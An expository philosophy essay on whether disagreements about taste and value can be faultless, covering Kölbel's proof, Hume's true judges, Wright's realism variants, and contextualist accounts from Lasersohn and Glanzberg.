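# Whether disagreements over evaluative judgements can be settled by a shared standard

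## Two people disagree and neither seems wrong

An evaluative judgement applies a word such as "tasty", "beautiful" or "wrong" (an evaluative predicate) to something such as a dish, a painting or an act. People often differ in these judgements, and sometimes nobody seems to be mistaken. Philosophers call a dispute in which nobody is mistaken a faultless disagreement. They disagree about whether any exist, and about what evaluative words would have to mean if they did. A more practical question underlying this debate is whether two people whose evaluations conflict are subject to a common standard, meaning tastes, criteria or values that make one claim true and the other false.

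Suppose that Ana and Ben share a tin of sardines. Ana finds them tasty and Ben does not, though both have eaten sardines before and neither has a cold. They also disagree about whether there are 25 chairs in the room. They will both assume that somebody has miscounted the chairs, and they will count again if the number matters. Ben may also try another mouthful of sardines, but neither of them expects it to reveal a mistake.

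In his 2003 Aristotelian Society paper *Faultless Disagreement*, Max Kölbel describes the contrast between disputes of fact and disputes of taste as a difference in the rules people pick up when they learn to speak and think. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in the room, nobody else can correctly believe that there are not, and every competent thinker knows this. No such rule seems to govern opinions about whether sardines taste good. Kölbel thinks it undeniable that people treat the two disputes differently, and he counts it against a theory if it cannot explain why.

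### What counts as a faultless disagreement

Kölbel's definition has two parts. It requires two thinkers, A and B, and a content p, where a content is what a sentence says on an occasion of use (philosophers also call it a proposition). The disagreement is faultless if

(a) A judges that p, while B judges that not-p; and

(b) neither of them has made a mistake.

Condition (a) excludes people who are talking past each other. If Ana praises the sardines and Ben complains about the anchovies, there is no single content that she accepts and he rejects. One of Kölbel's examples illustrates condition (b). Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Each has seen plenty of both painters' work and thought about it. Kölbel claims that each may hold exactly the view she ought to hold, so that it would be a mistake for either to change her mind. This is a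 stronger claim than that the dispute is hard to settle or that both women are reasonable. Two historians who have read different archives can reasonably disagree about the date of a battle even though at least one of them is wrong.

Some critics think that no disagreement could meet the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* entry, they hold that to disagree with people just is to find fault with their view. Whether they are right depends largely on what "disagreement" and "fault" mean, since both words have several senses.

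The thesis is also narrower than the slogan that there is no disputing about taste. Bob believes that the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, and Paul disagrees. If both have watched the films and considered the matter, perhaps neither is at fault. But if Bob has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he may simply be wrong, and a photograph or a talk with Paul might correct him. Kölbel therefore claims only that faultless disagreements are possible in a domain, and he allows that people can make ordinary errors there too.

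He thinks the intuition is strongest for taste, but his other candidates include moral value, the justification of beliefs and probability. For probability, he imagines Rob, who thinks that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark, who denies this. They started with different initial probabilities, and each has responded properly to the evidence. On a subjectivist view of probability, they can go on disagreeing without fault even after they have told each other everything they know.

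### A proof that somebody is always wrong

Kölbel sets out a short argument against all this in order to find its weak point. The argument combines the equivalence schema, a principle about belief, and classical logic. The equivalence schema is that it is true that p if and only if p. This looks almost empty, since anyone who accepts that there are 25 chairs should accept that it is true that there are 25 chairs, and vice versa. The principle about belief, which Kölbel labels (T), is that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. He means "mistake" in a fairly weak sense: if a content is not true, a person has a reason not to believe it, but other reasons may outweigh that one.

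The proof relies on two consequences of the equivalence schema. If p, then it is not true that not-p, because the truth of not-p would imply not-p, which contradicts p. Likewise, if not-p, then it is not true that p, because the truth of p would imply p, which contradicts not-p. Taking p to be the claim about sardines, the proof runs as follows.

1. Ana believes that sardines are tasty. (Assumption)
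2. Ben believes that sardines are not tasty. (Assumption)
3. Suppose that sardines are tasty.
4. Then it is not true that sardines are not tasty. (From 3, by the equivalence schema)
5. So Ben has made a mistake. (From 2 and 4, by T)
6. Suppose instead that sardines are not tasty.
7. Then it is not true that sardines are tasty. (From 6, by the equivalence schema)
8. So Ana has made a mistake. (From 1 and 7, by T)
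9. Therefore either Ana or Ben has made a mistake. (From 3 to 8)

Lines 1 and 2 restate condition (a). Lines 3 to 5 cover one possibility and lines 6 to 8 the other, without asserting either. Line 9 combines them by a rule called constructive dilemma. Classical logic guarantees that sardines are either tasty or not tasty, and somebody is mistaken in each case, so somebody is mistaken, which contradicts condition (b). The reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to Ana, Ben or sardines, so it applies to every disagreement. Switching to a weaker logic that does not guarantee "p or not-p" helps little, because Kölbel shows that a variant of the proof still rules out the claim that neither party is mistaken.

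The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects line 9 must reject an earlier line. Oddly, the argument applies equally to the sardines and the chairs, and it doesn't explain why people feel such a difference between them. Nor does it identify the person at fault or guarantee that anyone could find out. It also leaves open whose standard of tastiness applies, which Ben would probably ask at line 3.

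Four views have grown up around that question, and each can be placed by what it does to the proof.

- Objectivism, on which one standard makes evaluative claims true or false for everyone, accepts every line and rejects the description of the dispute as faultless.
- Contextualism, on which the situation of the speaker (the context of use) supplies a standard that becomes part of the content, rejects the description in lines 1 and 2, because Ana's belief concerns her standard, Ben's concerns his, and neither denies what the other believes.
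- Relativism, on which one content can be true by one standard and false by another, keeps lines 1 and 2 but rejects (T) as it stands, and in Kölbel's version puts in its place the principle that it is a mistake to believe what is untrue by one's own standard.
- Expressivism, on which evaluative claims express attitudes rather than describe facts, rejects the use of the equivalence schema and (T) in lines 4, 5, 7 and 8, on the ground that "sardines are tasty" is not the sort of thing that can be true or untrue.

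Kölbel calls objectivism "realism" and contextualism "indexical relativism". He groups them together because both deny that faultless disagreement ever happens. Objectivists hold that at least one party is at fault, while contextualists hold that the parties do not actually disagree. Relativists and expressivists try to allow for faultless disagreement, though Kölbel argues that expressivists ultimately cannot.

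People give three of the four answers unprompted. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, the philosopher John MacFarlane (2014) imagines somebody biting into an apple and saying "Tasty", and asks what the person meant. In his experience, people reply that the apple has a certain property (the objectivist answer), that it pleases the speaker (the contextualist answer), or that the remark was a verbal way of licking one's lips (the expressivist answer). MacFarlane thinks each gets something right about "tasty". He offers relativism, which hardly anyone proposes spontaneously, as a way of combining their advantages.

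### Where a standard could enter

Contextualists and relativists agree that somebody's tastes affect whether "sardines are tasty" is true, but they disagree about the stage at which those tastes come in. Both sides explain this difference using a theory from David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989). Kaplan developed it to explain indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference shifts with the speaker's situation.

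Suppose John and Mary each say "I am a doctor". In one sense their remarks have the same meaning, because they used the same sentence and the same rule governs it, namely that "I" refers to the speaker or writer. Kaplan calls this kind of meaning character. In another sense they said different things, since John said that John is a doctor and Mary said that Mary is. What each said is the content of the remark. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry, the content of Mary's remark is the pair ⟨Mary, being a doctor⟩, with Mary herself as a component.

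A content still has to meet the facts before it is true or false. Kaplan speaks here of a circumstance of evaluation, which is a possible state or history of the world, usually together with a time. If Mary qualified ten years ago, the content of her remark is true today. It was false when she was at school, and it is false in a possible history in which she took up law. So there are two steps on the way from a sentence to a truth value, and Kaplan represents each as a function:

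- character: context of use → content
- content: circumstance → truth value

Kaplan's best example of why we should keep the context apart from the circumstance is the sentence "I do not exist". When Mary says it, what she says is false, but it would have been true if she had never been born. There might be no speakers at all in that circumstance, so it would be pointless to look there for someone "I" could refer to. The context in which Mary speaks must first settle that "I" refers to her, and then we can ask whether what she said would be true in a given circumstance.

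The linguist Peter Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, uses the framework to explain what contradiction requires. If John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor", she has negated his sentence but has not contradicted him, and her "No" sounds strange. To contradict him she must negate the content of what he said, which requires changing the pronoun, as in "No, you're not a doctor". But if John says "The chili is tasty", Mary can naturally answer "No, the chili is not tasty". If "tasty" added the speaker's own tastes to the content, much as "I" adds the speaker, this "No" should sound strange too. Lasersohn takes this as strong evidence that Mary is denying the same content that John asserted. The evidence counts most directly against the version of contextualism on which each speaker refers only to his or her own tastes,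 and a contextualist may still look for another explanation of why the "No" sounds right.

A standard could therefore play a role at either of Kaplan's two steps. Contextualists place it in the first, where context helps to determine content, so they believe John and Mary have said different things. Relativists place it in the second, so that John and Mary have affirmed and denied the same thing, which may be true by John's standard and false by Mary's. Kaplan left some room for this, since he allowed that a circumstance might include a world, a time "and perhaps other features as well", and he considered location as one such feature. Relativists added a standard of taste to the list. Objectivists don't need a standard that differs from one person to the next at either step, because they think that once the content is fixed, the state of the world determines whether it is true.

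### Three questions about a shared standard

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two judges at a village chili contest, argue as though one of them must be wrong. It is a separate question whether one of them is wrong, and another whether they should find out which. Evidence about one of these three matters may leave the others open.

Is there already a shared standard that makes a chili tasty or not for both of them, whatever either of them likes? An objectivist can say yes and still accept that tastiness has something to do with people. MacFarlane points out that one could define "tasty" as having a flavour that pleases a normal human tongue in normal tasting conditions. The standard would then refer to human responses but would not depend on Ben's in particular. If his palate were unusual, he would be wrong about chili in roughly the way that a colour-blind person can be wrong about red.

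Speakers might presuppose a shared standard even if none exists, and the way they argue would then be evidence about their assumptions, not about the chili. Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, consider the possibility that people seem to themselves to disagree because they unreflectively believe in a single standard. If so, the impression of disagreement should fade once they learn better, or at most persist without affecting what they believe, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. This would support the form of contextualism that Marques and García-Carpintero defend, but they concede to relativists that it does not fully happen. A presupposition may also be more local than a belief about tastiness in general. Ana may assume only that she and Ben like the same sort of food, and discover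 when they eat the chili that they do not.

The contest needs a winner, so the judges have a reason to adopt a scoring rule as their shared standard before they start, even if nothing obliged them to follow one another's tastes until then. If Ben ignores the rule in the afternoon, the other judges can use it to correct him, but it does not show that he was wrong about chili the day before. Kölbel allows for such choices when he remarks that the rules governing our words are human institutions that could have been different, and that people are perhaps sometimes negotiating what those rules will be.

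Kölbel also discusses a general reason for wanting shared standards, which he takes from the philosopher Huw Price. When people treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, they have a motive to argue, and by arguing they exchange reasons and catch one another's mistakes. A community that ignored every disagreement would lose these benefits. Kölbel accepts that argument is valuable in this way, but not on every topic. Believing that sardines are tasty affects what a person is moved to eat, and whether that effect is appropriate depends on the person's constitution. He thinks it would be crazy to insist that everyone agree about sardines and to treat any disagreement as somebody's error.

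## The view that one standard settles the dispute

Objectivists accept the proof that somebody is always wrong, so they treat the dispute about sardines like the dispute about chairs. This view is attractive because truth, belief and logic work for "tasty" as they do for any other word, and objectivists need no special rule about mistakes.

The view that one standard settles the dispute also helps explain how people reason with evaluative words. Barry Smith, in *Relativism, Disagreement and Predicates of Personal Taste*, imagines two critics sharing a bottle of 2004 Burgundy that one of them calls delicious. The other replies that if this wine is delicious, then another 2004 wine in the same style by the same producer must be delicious too. But the first critic has already agreed that the other wine is not delicious, so this one can't be either. The argument has the form "if p then q; not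 q; so not p". Smith uses it to challenge expressivists, who have to explain how it can be valid if p and q can't be true or false. Objectivists don't face this problem because they hold that p and q can be true or false.

Objectivists can also explain why people argue over evaluative judgements. In MacFarlane's example, someone hears that Brussels sprouts are tasty and objects that they taste like grass and that their bitterness overwhelms every other flavour. Nobody would argue like this with a person who had only reported enjoying sprouts. On the objectivist view, the objection offers evidence on a question that both people are trying to answer, and it makes sense to ask someone who knows more. But an objectivist then has to explain what makes one person a better judge of sprouts, or of poems, than another.

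### Hume's true judges

The classic answer comes from David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume begins with two pieces of common sense that conflict. The first is that feelings refer to nothing beyond themselves, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right. Hume sympathizes with this because he believes beauty is not a quality in objects. The second is that anyone who ranked the seventeenth-century translator John Ogilby level with Milton would be as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume observes that people treat all tastes as equal only when the things they are comparing are nearly equal.

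Hume tries to settle the dispute by comparing taste with the senses. A man with a fever does not insist that his palate can judge flavours. Hume thinks that human beings share a constitution which makes certain qualities apt to please them, and that when such a quality fails to please somebody, the obstacle is usually in that person. He cites Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases Paris and London. Critics arrive at the rules of art by generalising from cases like this, so what pleases readers overrides the rules. If readers enjoy the very parts of Ariosto's poems that critics call faults, then those parts are not faults.

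Few people are free of obstacles. Hume's "true judge" has five qualities:

- delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient of a mixture, however small;
- practice in the particular art, including more than one reading of the work, because a first reading is hurried and confused;
- comparison with other works, without which a person may admire the coarsest daub;
- freedom from prejudice, which requires the judge to take up the position of the intended audience and to forget any friendship or quarrel with the author;
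- good sense, to see how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose.

The joint verdict of such people, wherever we can find them, is for Hume "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have found this harder to prove.

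In criticism, general rules serve the same purpose as the key in Hume's wine-tasting story. To correct a bad critic, Hume proposes showing him a principle of art, illustrating it with works in which he already feels its effect, and then proving that it also applies to the passage he failed to appreciate. The critic must then conclude that the fault is his own. This is a procedure for correcting someone's taste that starts from responses the person already has.

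The story proves less than Hume needs. The key shows that the kinsmen were right about the ingredients, but not that the wine was good or that the leather made it worse. A drinker who enjoyed a hint of leather could accept that the key was there and still reject the verdict. Smith concludes instead that both kinsmen were right, because each noticed one of two flavours that were both present, and that their case is therefore no model for a dispute in which one critic calls a wine delicious and the other denies it.

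Hume also gives objectivists only partial support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* entry, he treats verdicts of taste as sentiments that have no truth value and denies that they are objective in the way that matters of fact are. But he is not a relativist, because the main point of his essay is that some judgements of taste are better than others. An objectivist can adopt his standard and add that the joint verdict of true judges makes it true that a poem is beautiful.

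Even then the standard leaves some disputes open. Hume thinks differences in temperament and in the customs of one's age and country would remain however much the judges improved. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person likes concise writing and another likes ornament. Modern readers need some effort to accept princesses who fetch their own water. Where such a difference is "entirely blameless on both sides", Hume says, we look in vain for a standard that could reconcile the two opinions. He still holds that a critic who approves of only one kind of writing and condemns all the rest is in error. He also doesn't extend this allowance to morals, since he counts it a real flaw in a poem if the poet depicts vice without disapproval.

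Olivia and Felicity's disagreement about Matisse and Picasso might well fall into this category. If so, Hume agrees with Kölbel that neither is at fault, which a strict objectivist cannot accept.

### Finding the judges without begging the question

Hume has told us nothing if we can recognise true judges only by their liking for good works, and good works only by the approval of true judges. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, takes the standard statement of this charge of circularity from the philosopher Peter Kivy: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works.

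Kivy defends Hume by arguing that we can check some of the qualities without any settled opinion about art, since people also show good sense and freedom from prejudice in other parts of life. Windsor agrees about those two, but he thinks Kivy underestimates the problem with delicacy. We can't check what is in a poem the way we can check what is in a barrel of wine by emptying it. What a reader finds in a poem depends partly on the reader's imagination, much as a musician hears an octave where someone else hears only separate sounds. Delicacy also involves responding to what one finds with the right feeling.

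Another defender, Jeffrey Wieand, argues that the circle concerns only our knowledge. The true judges' verdict might make things beautiful even if nobody could tell who they were. Windsor replies that such a standard would be useless in practice and that we would have no reason to believe in it.

Hume argues that the test of time can identify good works without our first deciding who the true judges are. Homer's poems, for example, have pleased people in many ages and countries. Critics derive rules from such works and use the rules to find out whose taste is delicate. We can then trust those people's judgement of a new poem, much as we trust scales that we have checked with known weights.

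That makes the definitions no longer circular, but the two things are harder to separate in practice. Hume remarks that people of delicate taste acquire influence, and that many readers enjoy a fine passage only after somebody has pointed it out. Homer's reputation may therefore partly reflect what influential critics taught others to admire. Hume would answer that authority and prejudice can make a bad poet popular only for a time, while Homer has stayed popular through changes of government, religion and language. This is a fair answer for Homer, but it does little to settle disagreements about sardines, which people have eaten for centuries without agreeing on whether they are good.

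### Three kinds of realism

Kölbel, who calls objectivists realists, sorts modern versions of the view by how much they concede to the impression that nobody is at fault.

Unmitigated realists hold that one of the parties is wrong, and that our inability to discover which is just a limit on what we know. Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, calls this "rampant realism" and compares it with a theory of vagueness on which people start to be tall at an exact height that nobody knows. "Delicious" might similarly stand for a property whose nature our concept does not reveal, and snails would either have it or lack it. Wright asks what could have attached the word to such a property. Every competent speaker must call certain shades red, which helps to fix what "red" refers to even if its boundary is hidden, but there is no flavour that a competent speaker must call delicious. Smith adds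 that judgements of taste are so closely tied to experience that facts about taste beyond the reach of experience are especially implausible.

A more moderate realist could turn Hume's standard into a definition and say that the delicious is whatever well-qualified judges find delicious. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, doubts that anyone really believes people can be well qualified to judge basic matters of taste. His doubt seems right about rhubarb, but less obviously so about Burgundy, which people spend years learning to judge.

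Mitigated realists accept that one party believes something false, but add that both may have formed their beliefs without fault. Kölbel finds this position in Wright's *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), which introduced a test he called cognitive command. Wright explains the idea with cameras. If two photographs of one scene conflict, one of the cameras was faulty or somebody misused it. Likewise, if forming opinions on a subject is a way of representing independent facts, conflicting opinions should be traceable to some failure in how people reached them, such as prejudice or inattention. A subject has cognitive command if we can know, before looking at any particular dispute, that conflicting opinions on it involve such a failure. The test exempts disputes that arise from vagueness or from differences in how much evidence people demand.

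Talk of how many chairs there are passes the test. Wright suggested that talk of what is funny or delicious fails it, even though such claims can be true. He meant this to make relativism coherent, but Kölbel classes it as realism because, on this view, when Bob and Paul disagree about who was prettier, one of them still has an untrue belief.

Kölbel considers the position an improvement because it distinguishes the case of sardines from the case of chairs. But he questions whether the method Bob and Paul used was flawless. Each understood the question, had enough of the relevant evidence and reasoned without error, yet one of them reached a false conclusion. If the evidence did not settle the matter, a flawless thinker would not have formed a view.

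An objectivist might reply that good methods often mislead people. A careful detective can follow the evidence to the wrong suspect, perhaps because of a forged letter that she had no reason to suspect. But the forgery explains her mistake, and she will change her mind when she learns of it. To use this reply, the objectivist must suppose that there is something about sardines that Ana or Ben has yet to discover, as there was something to discover in Hume's wine. It is hard to imagine what that could be in a plain sardine, so Kölbel's objection is strongest against objectivism about simple tastes.

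Mitigated realists face another difficulty if they think that something can be delicious only if some suitably placed person could appreciate that it is. Wright finds this natural and generalises it into a principle of evidential constraint, which holds that if p, then it is feasible to know that p. If sardines are tasty, then it is feasible to know this, and Ben, who believes they are not, is wrong about something knowable. His error is a cognitive shortcoming, not just bad luck. If sardines are not tasty, Ana has the same shortcoming. So the principle rules out a disagreement in which neither party has a cognitive shortcoming.

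### The proof in a weaker logic

Wright responded by reconsidering the logic, and Kölbel calls the resulting view intuitionist realism. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it can be proved. They therefore do not assume that every statement is either true or false, and they do not infer p from "not not-p". The first version of the proof relied on sardines being either tasty or not tasty. Kölbel sets out a second version that relies instead on reductio ad absurdum, the rule that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction.

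1. Ana believes that sardines are tasty. (Assumption)
2. Ben believes that sardines are not tasty. (Assumption)
3. Neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake. (Assumption)
4. Suppose that sardines are tasty.
5. Then it is not true that sardines are not tasty. (From 4, by the equivalence schema)
6. So Ben has made a mistake. (From 2 and 5, by T)
7. Line 6 contradicts line 3, so sardines are not tasty. (Reductio of 4)
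8. Then it is not true that sardines are tasty. (From 7, by the equivalence schema)
9. So Ana has made a mistake. (From 1 and 8, by T)
10. Line 9 contradicts line 3, so it is not the case that neither has made a mistake. (Reductio of 3)

Intuitionists accept every step. Line 10 denies condition (b) of Kölbel's definition, so the disagreement is not faultless in their logic either. But they can reject the further step from "it is not the case that neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake" to "Ana or Ben has made a mistake", because it requires cancelling a double negation.

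Wright compares disputes of taste to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or refuted it when he wrote. If truth in mathematics requires the possibility of proof, and we have no guarantee of a proof either way, then we have no right to assert that the conjecture is either true or false. Wright calls a question a quandary for a person who does not know the answer, knows no way of finding out, does not know that there is a way, and does not know whether the answer can be known. Given evidential constraint, the requirement that truths about taste be knowable, we cannot insist that such a question has an answer that one party has missed.

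Kölbel raises two objections. First, people easily make up their minds about sardines, so he questions whether there is a quandary. Second, when an unmitigated realist says that one of the parties is mistaken, the intuitionist cannot deny it and can only keep quiet. Wright replies to the first objection that the comparison applies to matters of taste as a class. He has firm opinions about many of them, but he knows of nothing that ensures that one side is right in every such dispute.

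Wright's answer to the second depends on why people call a dispute faultless. He imagines that the philosopher Timothy Williamson loves stewed rhubarb, which Wright dislikes. If one of them has to be wrong, then once the argument reaches a stalemate, each should worry that he is the one, and it would be pig-headed to carry on regardless. If there is no impartial reason to think that either is wrong, neither has this worry and both can keep their opinions. Wright takes this to be the main point of calling the dispute faultless.

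He admits that this falls short of what we ordinarily say about taste, that nobody is wrong. Williamson thinks Wright is mistaken about rhubarb, and Wright thinks the same of Williamson. Someone who believes that neither is mistaken therefore disagrees with both, and must regard everyone as mistaken. The intuitionist can reject the rampant realist's hidden property of deliciousness, but cannot consistently believe that a disagreement contains no error.

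### The charge of chauvinism

MacFarlane argues against objectivism from the way people decide what to call tasty. People who know first-hand how a food tastes call it tasty if they like the flavour and not tasty if they don't. It would be bizarre to say that you hate the taste of espresso but are unsure whether it is tasty. Yet palates differ widely, even between siblings. If tastiness were the same property for everyone, liking a food would be a very unreliable sign of it, and people could trust that sign only by assuming that their own palates were better than others'. MacFarlane calls this assumption unreflective chauvinism and asks why people don't show it in other cases. For example, if others taste salt in a food and you don't, you begin to wonder whether you are ill.

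He also offers objectivists a reply. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a grammar test and asked them how they had done compared with the others. Those in the bottom quarter placed themselves, on average, at the sixtieth percentile, and seeing their classmates' answers did not correct their estimates. Perhaps we are all poor judges of tastiness and, like these students, lack the skill to notice. We seldom correct one another about food, so we lack the feedback that teaches colour-blind people their limits.

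MacFarlane finds this implausible. Children learn "tasty" when a parent says it about food they enjoy, and he cannot see how the word could have come to stand for something that most of us fail to detect. He would also expect a few reflective people to become agnostic about which foods are tasty, and he thinks there are none. His last example is Sam, who has eaten only supermarket apples and enrols in a four-week tasting course that the instructor assures him will completely change his tastes. Asked on the first day which of four apples is tastiest, Sam answers without hesitation. If Sam believes that his palate already detects tastiness, it is unclear why he is taking the course.

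The example is persuasive about apples, but Hume says that a person without practice in an art will pronounce on a work "with great hesitation and reserve". A newcomer to string quartets may say that she doesn't yet know whether a piece is any good, and may believe a friend who tells her that it is. Her hesitation, which MacFarlane looked for in the case of food and did not find, suggests that she thinks her judgement should meet a standard she has not yet mastered. An objectivist could concede that there is no common standard for apples and sardines and still defend one for quartets.

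## The view that speakers mean their own standards

Contextualists take Ana and Ben each to be talking about their own tastes, so they don't need one standard that covers both. Lasersohn used to give a similar answer when his students asked how sentences that are only matters of opinion could have truth conditions. He would point out that "My name is Peter Lasersohn" is true when he says it and false when almost anybody else does, and that "This chili is tasty" could vary from speaker to speaker in the same way. He later decided the comparison was wrong, and contextualists have been trying to answer his reasons ever since.

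### A hidden "for me"

In the simplest version of contextualism, "tasty" describes a relation between a food and a person, as "north of" describes a relation between two places. Speakers sometimes name the person, as when they say that roller coasters are fun for John. Lasersohn found a web page warning that some garden plants "are tasty to hungry deer". When speakers name nobody, the context determines who is meant, normally the speaker, so "The chili is tasty" means much the same as "The chili is tasty to me". Kölbel, in *Indexical relativism versus genuine relativism*, defines the view as claiming that this hidden indexicality is the only source of relativity, so each content is simply true or false.

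This version handles MacFarlane's puzzle about chauvinism well. If Ana is talking about what is tasty to Ana, her enjoyment is excellent evidence for what she says, and she needn't suppose her palate is better than Ben's. The version also extends easily to cases in which speakers adopt someone else's point of view. In one of Lasersohn's dialogues, Mary asks how Bill liked the rides, and John answers that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was a little too scary. John means that the merry-go-round was fun for Bill, regardless of how John feels about merry-go-rounds.

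Now suppose that John says "The chili is tasty" and Mary answers "No, the chili is not tasty". Written out with the hidden person in place, the contents are:

- John: tasty(chili, John)
- Mary: not-tasty(chili, Mary)

To contradict John, Mary would have to assert not-tasty(chili, John), meaning that he doesn't find the chili tasty. Instead, she has asserted that she doesn't find it tasty. Both assertions are true if John likes the chili and Mary doesn't, just as two people facing each other can truly say "The door is on my left" and "The door is not on my left".

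### The disagreement goes missing

Under these formulas, neither speaker is at fault because the two do not disagree. This conflicts with Lasersohn's observation that Mary's "No" sounds natural.

Zakkou's defence of contextualism, *Faultless Disagreement* (2019), illustrates the problem with two exchanges between Hannah and Sarah. If Hannah says "I like licorice", Sarah can reply "That's interesting! I don't like licorice." But if Hannah says "Licorice is tasty", it would be very odd for Sarah to reply "That's interesting! Licorice is not tasty." She would be more likely to say "No, it isn't." If "tasty" meant "tasty to me", both exchanges would be about the speakers' own tastes, and it would be hard to explain why "That's interesting!" sounds natural only in the first.

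Kölbel's case of a changed mind about Matisse raises the same difficulty with only one person. Suppose Olivia used to rank Matisse above Picasso and now ranks him below. We would say she has given up her old opinion. But if that opinion was that Matisse is better by the standard she had at the time, it is still true and she has no reason to give it up. Her change would be like no longer being hungry after lunch, which nobody calls a change of mind.

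A contextualist can soften this objection by tying the standard to something more stable than a passing reaction. Marques and García-Carpintero, in *Disagreement about Taste*, distinguish "is tasty" from "feels tasty to me now". They think "is tasty" normally concerns how a food affects people of a certain kind in suitable circumstances, so a speaker with a cold can be wrong about it. Olivia's earlier opinion might likewise have been false if she had overlooked something in Picasso that people with her sensibility admire. This reply helps if she has noticed something new, but if her sensibility has changed, the objection still applies, because her earlier opinion was true relative to the sensibility she had then.

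### Speaking for a group

The trouble comes from giving John and Mary different standards, so a contextualist may prefer to give them a shared one. Perhaps each is talking about what is fun or tasty for a group they both belong to.

Lasersohn tests this idea with an example of two people on a roller coaster. John says "This is fun!" and Mary answers "No, this isn't fun!" If both mean "fun for the two of us", and a ride is fun for a group only if every member enjoys it, then their claims conflict. Mary can also refute John, because she knows that she isn't enjoying herself.

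Then he reverses the order. Mary says "This is not fun" and John answers "Oh, yes it is!" Mary knows that the ride is not fun for her, so it cannot be fun for the pair, and John has no grounds for denying it. John would have to be irrational, have ignored what she said, or think he knows her mind better than she does. But John seems to be doing none of these things when he disagrees with her about the ride.

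We could relax the requirement, so that a ride is fun for a group if most of its members enjoy it. John might then think that Mary is unusual. But then he should be able to win the argument by showing her a survey, and Lasersohn thinks a survey obviously would not persuade her. If John and Mary have different groups in mind, they are talking past each other again. It doesn't help to say that a ride is fun if at least one person enjoys it, because Mary can sincerely say "This is not fun" while knowing that many people love roller coasters.

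Zakkou presents the choice between individual and group standards as a dilemma. Suppose Hannah likes licorice and Sarah hates it. If each speaks only for herself, both are right but they don't disagree. If each speaks for both of them, they disagree, but Sarah is right that licorice is not tasty to the pair. On the second reading, anyone who dislikes the food is automatically right, which is not how arguments about licorice usually go.

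### What "tall" already needs

Glanzberg (2007), in *Context, content, and relativism*, argues that Lasersohn gave up on group standards too soon. He notes that "tasty" and "fun" are gradable adjectives, a large and well-studied class that combines with words such as "very" and "somewhat", and he borrows Christopher Kennedy's account of them.

On Kennedy's account, an adjective such as "tall" assigns each thing a degree on a scale. To say that John is taller than Mary is to compare two degrees:

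tall(John) > tall(Mary)

When we say simply that John is tall, there is no second person to compare him with, so the context has to supply a cut-off, *s*:

tall(John) > *s*

The cut-off for "tall" is lower in a conversation about jockeys than in one about basketball players, so the same sentence about the same man can be true in one and false in the other. Explaining this does not require a special theory of truth, because the sentence has a different content in each conversation. "Tasty" also needs a cut-off. A cheeseburger may be tasty in a conversation about bad bar food but not in one about the best food in California.

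Glanzberg adds that "tasty" also involves an experiencer, a person or group whose reactions count. "Sushi is tasty to everyone on the west coast" is good English, while "John is tall to me" is not, at least with a similar meaning. "Everyone had a fun vacation" can mean that each person's vacation was fun for that person or for the people with them, which suggests that the experiencers vary along with "everyone". Glanzberg later stresses, in *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste* (2022), that accepting such an experiencer doesn't commit anyone to contextualism, since a relativist could accept it too. The case for contextualism therefore has to rest on how well it handles disagreement.

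If *E* is the group of experiencers, we can write Glanzberg's version of the chili dialogue like this:

- John: degree of tastiness(chili, *E*) > *s*
- Mary: degree of tastiness(chili, *E*) ≤ *s*

These contents contradict each other as long as *E*, *s* and the way of measuring tastiness for *E* stay the same, as they usually do in an ordinary conversation. But if John and Mary are thinking about food in separate rooms, Glanzberg thinks we can't tell whether they disagree until we know whose tastes each has in mind. They also don't disagree if John calls a modest chili tasty and Mary denies it after they have both tried the best sushi in the world, because the sushi has raised the cut-off.

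Glanzberg says that John and Mary may disagree about how much fun the roller coaster provides for a group, such as the two of them or people who seek thrills. People's enjoyment can be combined into a single scale in many ways, and he says the scale depends on context. He doesn't require that the ride be fun for every member of the group or for the average one.

This view relies heavily on context to set the standard, which raises the question of how context does so. Glanzberg replies that "tall" depends on context just as much. Someone can say without contradiction that Nadia is taller than the average gymnast but not tall for a gymnast, so the cut-off for a tall gymnast isn't simply the average height of gymnasts. No other simple rule works in every case either. Speakers' intentions, their interests and the course of the conversation all help to determine the cut-off, but nobody has a complete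 theory of how.

He also argues that relativists cannot easily limit their view to taste. In the philosopher Mark Richard's example, Mary has won a million dollars in a lottery. Didi says Mary is rich and Naomi says she is not, although both are comparing her with other New Yorkers. Richard concludes that the same content is true for Didi and untrue for Naomi, because people can negotiate where to draw the line for "rich". But people also negotiate which philosophers count when somebody says "Every philosopher is smart". If truth were relative to everything people can negotiate, the list of factors would have no obvious end. The logician Max Cresswell raised this worry in 1973 about an early theory of context, pointing out that to handle "Just fetch your Jim another pint", the theory would have to make truth depend on previous drinks.

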